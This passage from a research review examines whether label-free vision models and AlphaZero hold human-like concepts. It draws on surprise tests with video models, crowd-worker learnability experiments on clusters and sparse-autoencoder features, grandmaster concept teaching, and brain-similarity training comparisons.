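*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people recognise pictures that keep one of a network's output units, such as the one for "cup", highly active while changing the representation at an earlier stage as much as possible. An image generator trained on natural pictures produced the candidates, which kept the search away from pure noise. Changing the earliest stage mostly altered brightness and contrast, while changing later ones altered texture and pose. As the changes were made at deeper stages, people found the pictures easier to recognise for an ordinary network but harder for an adversarially trained one. The advantage of adversarial training therefore shrinks with depth, which a search that changes only the pixels wouldn't reveal.

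Metamers started from noise remain good evidence that a network's category extends to things no person would include, but they are weaker evidence about how the network groups the pictures it will be given in practice. Both matter for a claim such as "DINO has the concept dog", though a failure on noise shouldn't cancel a success on drawings and odd photographs. Repeating the 2025 searches on label-free models, with human judges, would show how much of the 2023 result depends on the starting point.

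### Success at a task without human concepts

Success at a task learned without labels is not enough to show that a model has human-like concepts. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) demonstrates this with a game in which two networks see the same pair of pictures. One sends a symbol for the target picture, and the other uses the symbol to choose between the two. Nobody tells them what the symbols mean. The networks learned to communicate very well about photographs, but the trained networks also succeeded when the pictures contained only random noise, so their success with photographs doesn't show that they had developed something like words for objects.

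The symbols' meanings can't have depended on objects such as dogs or cars, because noise contains none. Two symbols meaning "the brighter picture" and "the darker picture" would be enough to win almost every round. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that the two networks' internal representations had become very similar but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in the photographs.

The same caution applies to DINO's student and teacher networks, which are also trained to produce matching outputs. An easy control is to test a model on inputs that contain none of the supposed concepts. If the model still succeeds, it was probably using something other than those concepts.

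### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists use *violation-of-expectation* experiments to study infants who can't yet name things. An infant watches a possible event and an impossible one, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, the researchers infer that the infant expected the toy to remain. Many video models learn by predicting what comes next, so researchers can test them in a similar way without a labelled readout.

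*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applies the violation-of-expectation test to V-JEPA, a self-supervised model that predicts the representation of upcoming frames instead of their pixels. "Surprise" at each moment is the distance between the predicted representation and the one the model computes once the frames arrive. Researchers usually average surprise over the video and count the model as correct if the average is higher for the impossible version than for a matched possible one, so guessing would be right half the time. V-JEPA's prediction errors distinguished possible from impossible events for some kinds of event, with no training on the test and nothing added to the model.

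Later results are more modest. *IntPhys 2* (2025) includes a scene in which a ball rolls behind an object and should reappear. V-JEPA's surprise rose when the ball entered and sped up, but it was no higher when the ball failed to reappear. The ball had been visible almost 200 frames earlier, which was still within the model's input, but the model apparently didn't use this information.

In *Time-JEPA* (2026), a model trained on video and physical time series identified the impossible video in 57.8% of pairs. A matched model trained on video alone scored 2.2 points lower. The test has 2,048 pairs covering eight properties of objects, so the first model's score is very unlikely to be luck, but it is still much closer to guessing than to a reliable grasp of what objects can do.

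Averaging makes these scores fragile. Suppose a video has 200 frames and an impossible event raises the surprise by 0.5 in 10 of them. The average rises by only 0.025, and a small difference in lighting elsewhere could easily outweigh that. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted the surprise of several V-JEPA models frame by frame. The curves for possible and impossible videos looked much alike, even for a pair that all the models had classified correctly. The paper concludes that accuracy based on average surprise is highly sensitive to noise.

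A model may also give the correct answer for the wrong reason. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that average surprise over the whole scene can't show whether a model reacted to the impossible event or to some other difference between the videos. Measuring surprise only at the place and time of the violation is a better test. Infant research has a similar problem, since babies may look longer at something just because it's new or visually striking. Experimenters partly control for this by first showing the infants similar scenes until they lose interest.

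Surprise tests measure a model's response without human labels, but people still decide which events to stage and which of them count as impossible. A model might have a consistent expectation about moving textures that no psychologist has thought to test. Researchers could look for such expectations by finding the moments in ordinary videos where the model's prediction error is highest and asking people whether those moments surprised them. People's reactions would show which of the model's expectations they share.

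## Whether people can learn a model's categories

Most of the tests so far score a model against human answers. Researchers can also do the reverse by showing people examples of a grouping from the model and measuring whether they can pick out new members. The model's grouping determines which answers are right, and nobody has to name it. This is the most direct way to test whether people can learn a concept, but it doesn't show that the concept is human-like, since people can learn groupings they have never used before.

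### Ten examples and two new pictures

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a short task for crowd workers. A participant sees ten random pictures from one of the model's clusters, then two new pictures, and chooses which of the two belongs with the ten. Let $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c$ be the ten examples from cluster $\mathcal{X}_c$, $x_0$ the new member and $x_1$ the distractor. A coin toss $z$ sets the order of the two new pictures, and the participant's answer is $h$. The cluster's *coherence* is the share of correct answers over many such tests $T$:

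$$C(\mathcal{X}_c) = \mathbb{E}_T\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{z = h(\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c, x_z, x_{1-z})\}\bigr].$$

Random guessing would score 0.5. The clusters, 3,000 per model, came from two early self-supervised models, SeLa and MoCo, both trained on ImageNet photographs without the labels. SeLa sorts pictures into clusters as part of its training, while MoCo's clusters came from running k-means on its finished representations.

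The team used ImageNet's labels only to sort the clusters by *purity*, which is

$$\Pi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the labels inside the cluster. A purity of 1 means that all the pictures share one label. The scale is easy to misread, because a cluster spread evenly over ten labels still has a purity of 0.67. A purity between 0.4 and 0.5 is as mixed as an even spread over 32 to 63 labels, so such a cluster doesn't match any ImageNet category.

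The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the purity ranges. Each percentage is based on ten clusters and 600 answers. "Random" distractors could come from anywhere outside the cluster, while "nearest" distractors came from the cluster with the most similar average representation.

| Purity | SeLa, random | SeLa, nearest | MoCo, random | MoCo, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
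| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

For comparison, people scored 99.0% on 20 of ImageNet's own categories with random distractors. They did nearly as well on clusters that contained images from dozens of those categories, so people can understand a cluster even if it matches human labels poorly. One SeLa cluster consisted of babies. ImageNet has no category for babies, and the most common label in the cluster was "bassinet". People can easily recognise this grouping, but a probe for ImageNet's labels would not detect that the model had learned it.

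### Why the nearest cluster is so much harder

If participants either know the answer or guess, a score of 94.2% means they knew it in 88% of the trials, and a score of 60.0% means they knew it in only 20%. People had learned something from the ten examples, but seldom enough to tell the cluster from its closest neighbour.

A participant can score highly against random distractors after learning a much broader category than the model's. Suppose a cluster contains brown dogs lying on grass, and a participant learns only "dog" from the examples. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so roughly 12% of random distractors show a dog. The participant gets the other 88% of trials right, and half of the 12% by guessing, for a score of about 94%. If the distractors came from a neighbouring cluster of brown dogs lying on carpets, the same participant would score 50%.

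This is close to what the real clusters looked like. Both models tended to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings, activity and pose rather than by breed. SeLa also had separate clusters for beach and indoor volleyball, a distinction that most people would find natural but that ImageNet doesn't make.

The low scores against the nearest cluster are harder to interpret, because there may have been no difference between the clusters to learn. The team had asked for three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels, so the algorithm probably split some natural groups into two nearly identical clusters. Laina and colleagues consider this likely, and point out that several low-scoring clusters are easy to interpret. Participants also disagreed with one another, which supports this explanation, because people who had all learned the same wrong rule would have agreed. For SeLa clusters with a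 purity of 0.4 to 0.5, agreement was 0.88 with random distractors and 0.15 with the nearest cluster, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

As with sparse autoencoders, repeating the procedure from different random starts would help. If a boundary stays the same across runs but people can still only guess which side of it an item falls on, it would be a much better candidate for a distinction that the model makes and people can't.

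The study includes one such comparison, between the two models. SeLa's and MoCo's clusters scored 44.0 with each other on adjusted mutual information, a measure of how well two groupings match, where 100 is identical. They scored 40.7 and 37.3, respectively, with ImageNet's categories. Two different training methods had apparently found some of the same groupings that ImageNet lacks. However, both models used the same network design and photographs. Which groupings match best also depends on the measure. When the team gave MoCo 1,000 clusters and used the adjusted Rand index, SeLa was slightly closer to ImageNet (8.3 out of 100) than to MoCo (6.8).

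### Descriptions in place of examples

The team then replaced the ten pictures with a short written description of the cluster and asked people to choose between the same pairs of pictures. If people can learn a cluster from examples but not from a description, they may be able to see the grouping but not easily put it into words.

For most clusters, people did about as well with descriptions as with example pictures. With descriptions of the SeLa clusters that had a purity of 0.4 to 0.5, they answered 95.3% of questions correctly, about the same as with examples. For ImageNet's categories, they scored 95.6% with names, slightly worse than with pictures, perhaps because the test included names such as "lesser panda" and "admiral" (a butterfly) that not everyone can picture.

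The interesting differences are in the lowest purity range, where descriptions raised the score for SeLa from 71.8% to 84.2% but lowered it for MoCo from 89.8% to 78.3%. Some of the SeLa clusters contain blurry or grainy photographs of unrelated things, and the words "low quality photo" convey what they share faster than ten example pictures do. For MoCo, people evidently saw something in the ten pictures that the written descriptions missed. Language may be unable to capture it, or a few of the descriptions may just have been poor, and ten clusters are too few to tell which.

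Automatic descriptions did nearly as well overall, but their failures show that a description can name a familiar object instead of what a cluster's members have in common. The captioning system produced "tennis ball" for a cluster whose members seemed to share a felt-like material, which participants who saw examples could notice for themselves. It produced "cup of coffee" for a cluster with black circles.

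### Pointing at a feature

A choice between two pictures can also let people succeed without learning the category. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* shows this with an older version of the task, in which people see pictures that strongly activate a feature and others that barely activate it, then pick which of two new pictures activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000. These should have been useless, yet people still scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50's features and 53.6% on a vision transformer's. They could do this by elimination. If the barely activating pictures all show corn, the new picture with corn in it is probably the wrong answer, whatever the feature responds to.

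These hidden baselines can reverse the ranking of two models. In the original experiment, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the ResNet-50 was about 23 points above its own baseline and the transformer about 26. Laina and colleagues didn't show participants any non-members beforehand, so participants couldn't use this shortcut.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each of six vision models, yielding up to 7,680 features per model. For each feature tested, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each photograph. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph.

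The score depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the picture where the activation is lower than at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the share where it is lower than average. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If 70% of the picture is below average, a click on a spot with higher activation than 94% of the picture scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.24/0.3 = 0.9$. A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, which the paper treats as chance. But random clicks over this picture would average 0.40, because most of it is below average. A score of 0.5 is therefore slightly better than chance when a feature is concentrated in a small area.

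In a second task, people described a feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. *Plausibility* is how closely the description matches image patches where the feature is active, as scored by CLIP. The chance level is 0.19. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as scored by a language model that compares sentences. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

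| Model | Learned from | Location (× 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
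| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which was trained on labels, scored higher on location and on both description measures than any of the four newer models, which are about the same size. But people could learn a good deal about the label-free features. DINOv3's typical score of 80 is well above chance and almost the same as the smaller supervised model's.

The lack of labels also can't fully explain the lower scores. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both learned without labels and are nearly nine points apart, while CLIP and SigLIP both learned from text and are eight points apart. The higher-scoring models' features tend to be active in small, well-defined regions. Across the six models, a measure of this concentration correlated 0.91 with the location score. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why it scores higher than DINOv2.

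The paper suggests that the newer models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people, but this seems premature. A feature for "indoors" or "overcast light" would be active across most of a picture, so people would find it hard to point at even though the concept is ordinary. Descriptions of the newer models' features were also less plausible and less consistent. The difficulty of pointing can't explain that, but a feature spread across the picture is probably harder to describe as well.

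The lead over DINOv3 also depends on the heatmap method. When the team rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B scored 73.8 and DINOv3 scored 72.4, so the gap shrank from more than six points to less than two. The smaller supervised model fell behind DINOv3, scoring 69.2. DINOv2 was well behind with both methods, scoring 64.9 with the second.

People were also more confident in their written descriptions for DINOv2 than for any of the other five models, even though DINOv2 had the lowest location and agreement scores. Their confidence correlated only weakly with how plausible (0.34) or consistent (0.30) the descriptions were. This is a good reason to distrust the informal test in which a researcher looks at a few top pictures for a DINOv2 feature and finds its meaning obvious.

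### Which kinds of similarity go with learnable features

The team also checked whether people more easily learn the features of models that judge similarity as people do. Agreement with the THINGS judgments, which mostly compare quite different objects, correlated 0.84 with the location score and 0.85 with both description scores. For the coarse triplets in Levels, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and weren't statistically significant.

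Fine distinctions showed no such pattern. The correlation with location was 0.20 for the fine triplets in Levels and −0.41 for NIGHTS, another collection of detailed visual comparisons. The overlap between the image regions important to a model and the regions people look at also had little correlation with location (0.14). Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, had no significant correlation with location either (−0.48).

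A model with roughly human broad categories would plausibly have features that people can learn. But the team tested quite a few correlations across only six models, so three results with p-values around 0.03 are weak evidence. The paper also acknowledges that concentrated features and coarse similarity may be correlated across these models, in which case the data can't show which of them matters.

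### Where labels come back in

People can learn to locate a feature that nobody has named, but the team still had to choose which features to test, and they used ImageNet to do it. They trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels for each model and took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories. They tested the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction for each photograph. This covered about one feature in seven for the two DINO models. A feature that DINOv2 uses for something unrelated to ImageNet's categories was unlikely to be tested.

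This selection may also make the clicking task easier than it looks. Features that help to classify a photograph probably tend to be active on its main object, so a participant who ignored the explanation and clicked on that object might do fairly well, especially with a model trained to recognise such objects. Repeating the clicking task with uninformative examples would test this. The paper reports that control for the older two-choice task, but not for its own clicking task.

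The plausibility score depends on language. CLIP was trained on captions, so it may underrate an accurate description of something captions seldom mention, such as a particular kind of edge. CLIP is also one of the six models being tested. The team therefore repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. Among the models of equal size, the supervised ViT-B always ranked first and SigLIP last, so the choice of CLIP doesn't explain those two positions. But all the scorers were trained on human text and could underrate the same descriptions. The location score avoids this problem because people only have to click.

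### Teaching grandmasters new chess concepts

With photographs, it is unclear whether people learned a new concept or recognised an old one. Chess offers a better chance of finding a new concept, because AlphaZero plays better than any person. McGrath and colleagues had probed AlphaZero for concepts that people already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. A journal published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

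The team began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, which is a large difference at this level. Whatever separated the two versions was presumably something that AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and other lines that it rates as worse. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The team looked for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that solves

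$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as in the rejected one. Minimising $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $\mathbf{v}$, keeps most of them at zero, as the penalty on the chess probes did. A vector of zeros meets these conditions as written, so a working version must also require some minimum difference in strength. This is a *convex optimisation* problem, so any solution that can't be improved by a small change is the best overall.

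Suppose a layer has only two activations. In the preferred line, they are $(2, 1)$ after the first move and $(4, 1)$ after the second. In the rejected line, they are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$. If the concept must be stronger in the preferred line by at least 1 after each move, the smallest solution is $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$. The concept's strength is then 2 in the preferred line and 1 in the rejected line after the first move, and 4 and 2 after the second. This makes the concept whatever the first activation measures. Real layers have thousands of activations, and many directions can satisfy a few inequalities, so the team added more rejected lines that branch off at later moves. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

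This search uses no human labels. To check whether it finds real concepts, the team first ran a simpler version on positions with known labels. The inequalities held for 99% of new examples when the concepts were the presence of particular pieces, and for 76% when they were Stockfish's concepts.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

Most of the directions the search found were useless for teaching people, because they applied to a single position or captured something already familiar. The team used two filters to remove them.

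The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the team collected *prototypes*, positions in which the preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The team trained it on some of the prototypes, with the final version's move probabilities as targets, and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more after training on prototypes than on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the prototypes had something specific in common. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

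The second filter was for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and calculated the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. A concept's novelty score is the difference between two reconstruction errors,

$$\min_{\beta} \Bigl\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{h} \Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Bigl\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{a} \Bigr\rVert^2,$$

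where the $\mathbf{u}_i^h$ are the main directions for human games and the $\mathbf{u}_i^a$ those for AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better. The team kept a concept only if the score was positive for every number of directions $k$ that they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates were left.

This is a sensible way to measure novelty without asking anyone's opinion, but it is based on what appears in human games, not on what grandmasters know. An idea that every grandmaster understands but hardly anyone risks playing could pass the filter.

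### Four grandmasters, thirteen concepts

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they solved puzzles without help. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any name or explanation of the concept. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

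| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with provoking weaknesses. In one of its first-phase puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to that square. This left Black's king weaker, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

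Another concept, which favours space over material, didn't transfer. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move in one puzzle before any teaching. After the teaching, in a new position, they rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could answer with a rook move that seemed to keep an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's line, White then exploited the rook's awkward position.

The numbers are too small for strong claims, as the team acknowledges. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't produce a standard error much below 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the average gain would still be nearly three standard errors above zero. A cruder test that counts only the direction of the ten changes gives weaker evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely,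 a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. After the second phase, the grandmasters knew that the right answer was often a slow, counterintuitive move, and this alone could have raised their scores. The team accepts that this priming is possible but thinks it is less likely in players who routinely look for unusual ideas. The student networks had a suitable control, since some of them trained on random positions. To test for priming in people, other grandmasters could study random positions from AlphaZero's games for the same amount of time.

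The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. In the third phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then chose another. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, possibly because the players were more comfortable with their usual strategies. A player who considers a move only because of what they saw in the second phase has learned something, even if their answer is scored as wrong.

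### From learnable to human-like

The baby cluster and the bishop puzzles would both count as successes, but they support different conclusions. Participants in the 2020 study presumably had the concept "baby" already and only had to recognize it in the ten pictures, so their success is evidence that the model has a human-like concept. The grandmasters solved a quarter of their puzzles before any teaching, so they mostly weren't yet applying AlphaZero's ideas. Their result, if it holds up, is evidence of a concept that people lacked and could learn.

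Telling these cases apart therefore requires a test before the teaching, like the grandmasters' first phase. The speed of learning is less reliable, because people need only an example or two to recognise an old concept but could also quickly learn a new one that combines familiar parts, like "animals photographed from below at close range". A more informative test would be to let people sort the same pictures freely before they see any of the model's groupings, and check whether they produce the model's grouping.

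People can also give the right answers for a different reason than the model. Suppose a model groups pictures of anglers holding up fish by the hands and the pose. A participant sees ten examples, concludes that the category is "fish" and gets every test right, because the new members also show anglers with fish. Testing with pictures of fish without anglers, and of anglers without fish, would reveal the difference. So would the clicking task, since the participant would click on the fish and the heatmap would highlight the hands. This is an advantage of asking where a feature is active as well as which pictures activate it.

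Learnability is still worth measuring. If a model grouped pictures by a texture too fine for the eye to see, people would fail to learn the category however many examples they saw, so success rules out many of the stranger explanations for a model's performance. Success also shows that people can learn the concept, which is arguably what matters to anyone who wants to understand the model. But it isn't evidence that the model and people arrived at the same concept independently.

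A failure to learn is much weaker evidence than a success. Most people would solve none of the chess puzzles, even after teaching, but that would not show that the concepts are beyond human understanding. The grandmasters had the necessary background, but they saw only four solved positions per concept and had limited time. The crowd workers saw ten members of a cluster and no non-members, which made it hard to tell where the category ended.

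Researchers can test these explanations one at a time by adding examples, giving feedback, allowing more time or recruiting experts. They can also give the same examples to another network, as Schut and colleagues did with earlier versions of AlphaZero. If the network learns the concept, the examples contain enough information, and the difficulty lies with the human learner or the conditions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the network can go through its examples fifty times, which a grandmaster can't do. Still, it would be reasonable to suspect that people can't learn a category if experts stayed near chance despite plenty of examples and feedback, while another network learned it easily and its boundary stayed the same from one clustering to the next. The studies so far haven't tested any grouping this thoroughly.

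## Training experiments that vary what people supplied

A label-free model could do well on every kind of sound test without researchers knowing why it resembles us. The world may have natural divisions that any good learner will find, or people may have built in the resemblance through the many things they supply besides labels. Both explanations predict the same score for a finished model. To distinguish between them, researchers have to train new models and change or remove some of what people supplied.

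### Human choices in unlabelled photographs

People usually put the thing they care about near the middle of a photograph. For a model that learns by matching crops of the same photograph, this works like a weak label. If each crop is half as wide and half as high as the photograph and has a random position, it always includes the centre point, so a dog standing there appears in both crops. If the dog is tiny and stands a tenth of the way in from the left and top edges, a crop includes it only 4% of the time, and two independent crops both include it in about one in 625 pairs. Matching crops therefore teaches the model mostly about whatever photographers put in the centre, such as the anglers holding up fish in ImageNet.

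The choice of which images to collect matters as well as how people frame them. ImageNet contains more breeds of dog than most people see in their lives. Newer training sets are much larger but still draw on ImageNet. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, report that DINOv3's pool of images included street views and ImageNet itself as well as the Instagram posts.

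People also design the distortions that a self-supervised model learns to ignore. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, summarise a 2021 comparison in which supervised and self-supervised networks had very similar middle layers. The final layers of the supervised networks emphasised classes, while those of the self-supervised networks emphasised whatever stays the same under the distortions.

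Finally, developers may choose which version of a model to release by its ImageNet accuracy. Human labels then influence the choice of model, just as they influence the choice of a sparse autoencoder when it is selected by how well its features match ImageNet's classes.

### Changing one thing at a time

To isolate the effect of a single human contribution, researchers can run a controlled experiment in which they train one architecture from scratch several times, change only that contribution between runs, and apply the same measure to every network, including one with random weights. Comparing finished models such as DINOv3 and CLIP is a poor substitute because they differ in data, size and training objective at once. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) used controlled comparisons to separate the effects of architecture, task and training.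 It found that training on a realistic categorisation task made a network more brain-like, but the training procedure alone did not.

Many of these experiments compare networks with brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood flow at thousands of small locations, called voxels, while a person looks at pictures. Researchers can compare similarity structures with RSA, or fit an *encoding model* that predicts the brain responses $\mathbf{Y}$ from the network's activations $\mathbf{X}$ by minimising

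$$\lVert \mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}\mathbf{W} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{W} \rVert^2.$$

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new pictures. Nobody has to name or sort anything, which is an advantage. But $\mathbf{W}$ reweights the network's features, so an encoding score has the same weakness as a fitted similarity score.

Brain scores are also rather insensitive to particular concepts. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports that networks trained on different tasks had very similar scores once they had at least a million training images. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced each network to the fewer than ten dimensions it shared most widely with other networks, and its similarity to the brain changed little. This convergence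 supports the useful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it also means that a network could lack most human concepts and still get a good brain score.

### The same photographs with and without labels

In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) trained versions of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on ImageNet with and without the labels. Training without labels moved the representations of five distorted crops of each photograph towards their average and away from the representations of 4,096 recently processed images.

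Training with labels helped networks separate ImageNet's categories much better. Nearest-neighbour classification of the pictures was 58.8% accurate with the supervised network's representations, 37.3% with the self-supervised ones and 3.5% with untrained ones. The results were different for the brain data. The table shows how much of the explainable variation in brain similarity structure each kind of network accounted for, from the earliest visual areas to the front of the object-processing pathway.

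| Pictures | Brain region | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight items at five orientations | Early | 88% | 82% |
| | Middle | 84% | 91% |
| | Front | 94% | 87% |
| 72 everyday objects | Early | 74% | 65% |
| | Middle | 47% | 41% |
| | Front | 32% | 28% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the supervised network was never significantly better. The untrained network was competitive in the early areas and partly in the middle ones, so only the front region gives clear evidence about the effect of training. Both trained networks left about 70% of the variation among everyday objects unexplained in that region. Newer self-supervised models with much higher ImageNet accuracy didn't close that gap.

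These scores come from a method that fits weights for each voxel before comparing similarities. Konkle and Alvarez acknowledge that the method also greatly raised the untrained networks' scores and may be too flexible. Without the fitting, the two kinds of training still gave about the same scores, except that the supervised network did better in the front region on the rotated items.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 224 models. With other factors held constant, models that learned from images alone predicted brain responses nearly as well as models that learned from images with text. But many models with clearly different representations got similar scores, so Conwell and colleagues suspected that the usual comparison methods are too flexible. Labels and text may therefore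 matter more than the similar scores suggest.

*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* separated the effect of the training objective from that of the distortions by comparing a contrastive AlexNet with a supervised one that used the same crops, colour changes and flips. The distortions didn't improve the supervised network's match with mouse visual areas. They could still matter a great deal in self-supervised training, where they define which pictures count as the same.

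### Eight categories in place of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, varied the number of categories instead of removing them. They took a finished *source* network, such as CLIP, and ran about 1.26 million ImageNet pictures through it. They then found the principal components of its representations, which are the directions along which the pictures vary most. Let $z_{ij}$ be picture $i$'s position along direction $j$ and $m_j$ the median position. Each direction gives one binary digit,

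$$b_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_{ij} > m_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the first $n$ digits together define $2^n$ classes. With three directions, a picture above the median on the first and third and below it on the second gets the code 101, one of eight. The numbers of classes ran from 2 to 64.

New networks then learned to predict these codes, starting from random weights. The main networks resembled AlexNet, and each was trained three times with different random seeds. The comparison network had the same design, pictures and training procedure, but learned ImageNet's original 1,000 categories. Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare the networks with fMRI data from eight people, recordings from two macaques, and the THINGS similarity judgments. They chose each network's best layer on one set of items and reported that layer's score on another.

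Networks trained with as few as eight classes were at least as similar to high-level visual cortex as the 1,000-class network was, in both species, and they agreed substantially better with human similarity judgments. The network with eight CLIP-derived classes was closer than the 1,000-class network to human judgments for 82% of the objects, and its overall score was higher than that of every finished model in the comparison, including DINOv3 and CLIP. Mehta and Bonner didn't test whether its differences from the finished models were statistically significant. Networks trained on 10,000 pictures with coarse labels also beat the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. The general pattern held for three newer architectures.

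The source of the labels mattered, as the table shows. Each comparison is with the matched 1,000-class network.

| Source of the coarse labels | Human categories or text behind them | High-level human visual cortex | Human similarity judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text paired with images | Reached its level | Higher from 2 classes |
| AlexNet | ImageNet's labels | Reached its level | Higher from 2 classes |
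| Supervised vision transformer | Category labels | Reached its level | Higher from 2 classes |
| DINOv3 | None in its training | Reached its level | Higher from 8 classes |
| WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns | Word meanings | Higher at 57 classes | Higher from 10 classes |
| Natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor | Chosen directly by the researchers | Similar with 8 classes | Higher with 8 classes |

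Mehta and Bonner derived labels from raw pixels by shrinking each picture to 64 × 64 pixels and applying the same median splits to the colour values. Networks trained on these labels had lower brain scores than an untrained network. This suggests that learning to sort pictures into a few groups isn't enough to make a network more brain-like, and that an untrained baseline isn't a minimum score.

### What the coarse labels carry over

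An eight-class label contains at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for a choice among 1,000 categories. This limits how much information the label gives about one picture, but not how much human knowledge went into sorting the pictures, as Mehta and Bonner point out in their methods. The small number of bits therefore doesn't show that these networks received little human supervision. If a zoologist sorts a million animal photographs into eight boxes, a student who sees only the box numbers still benefits from the zoologist's training.

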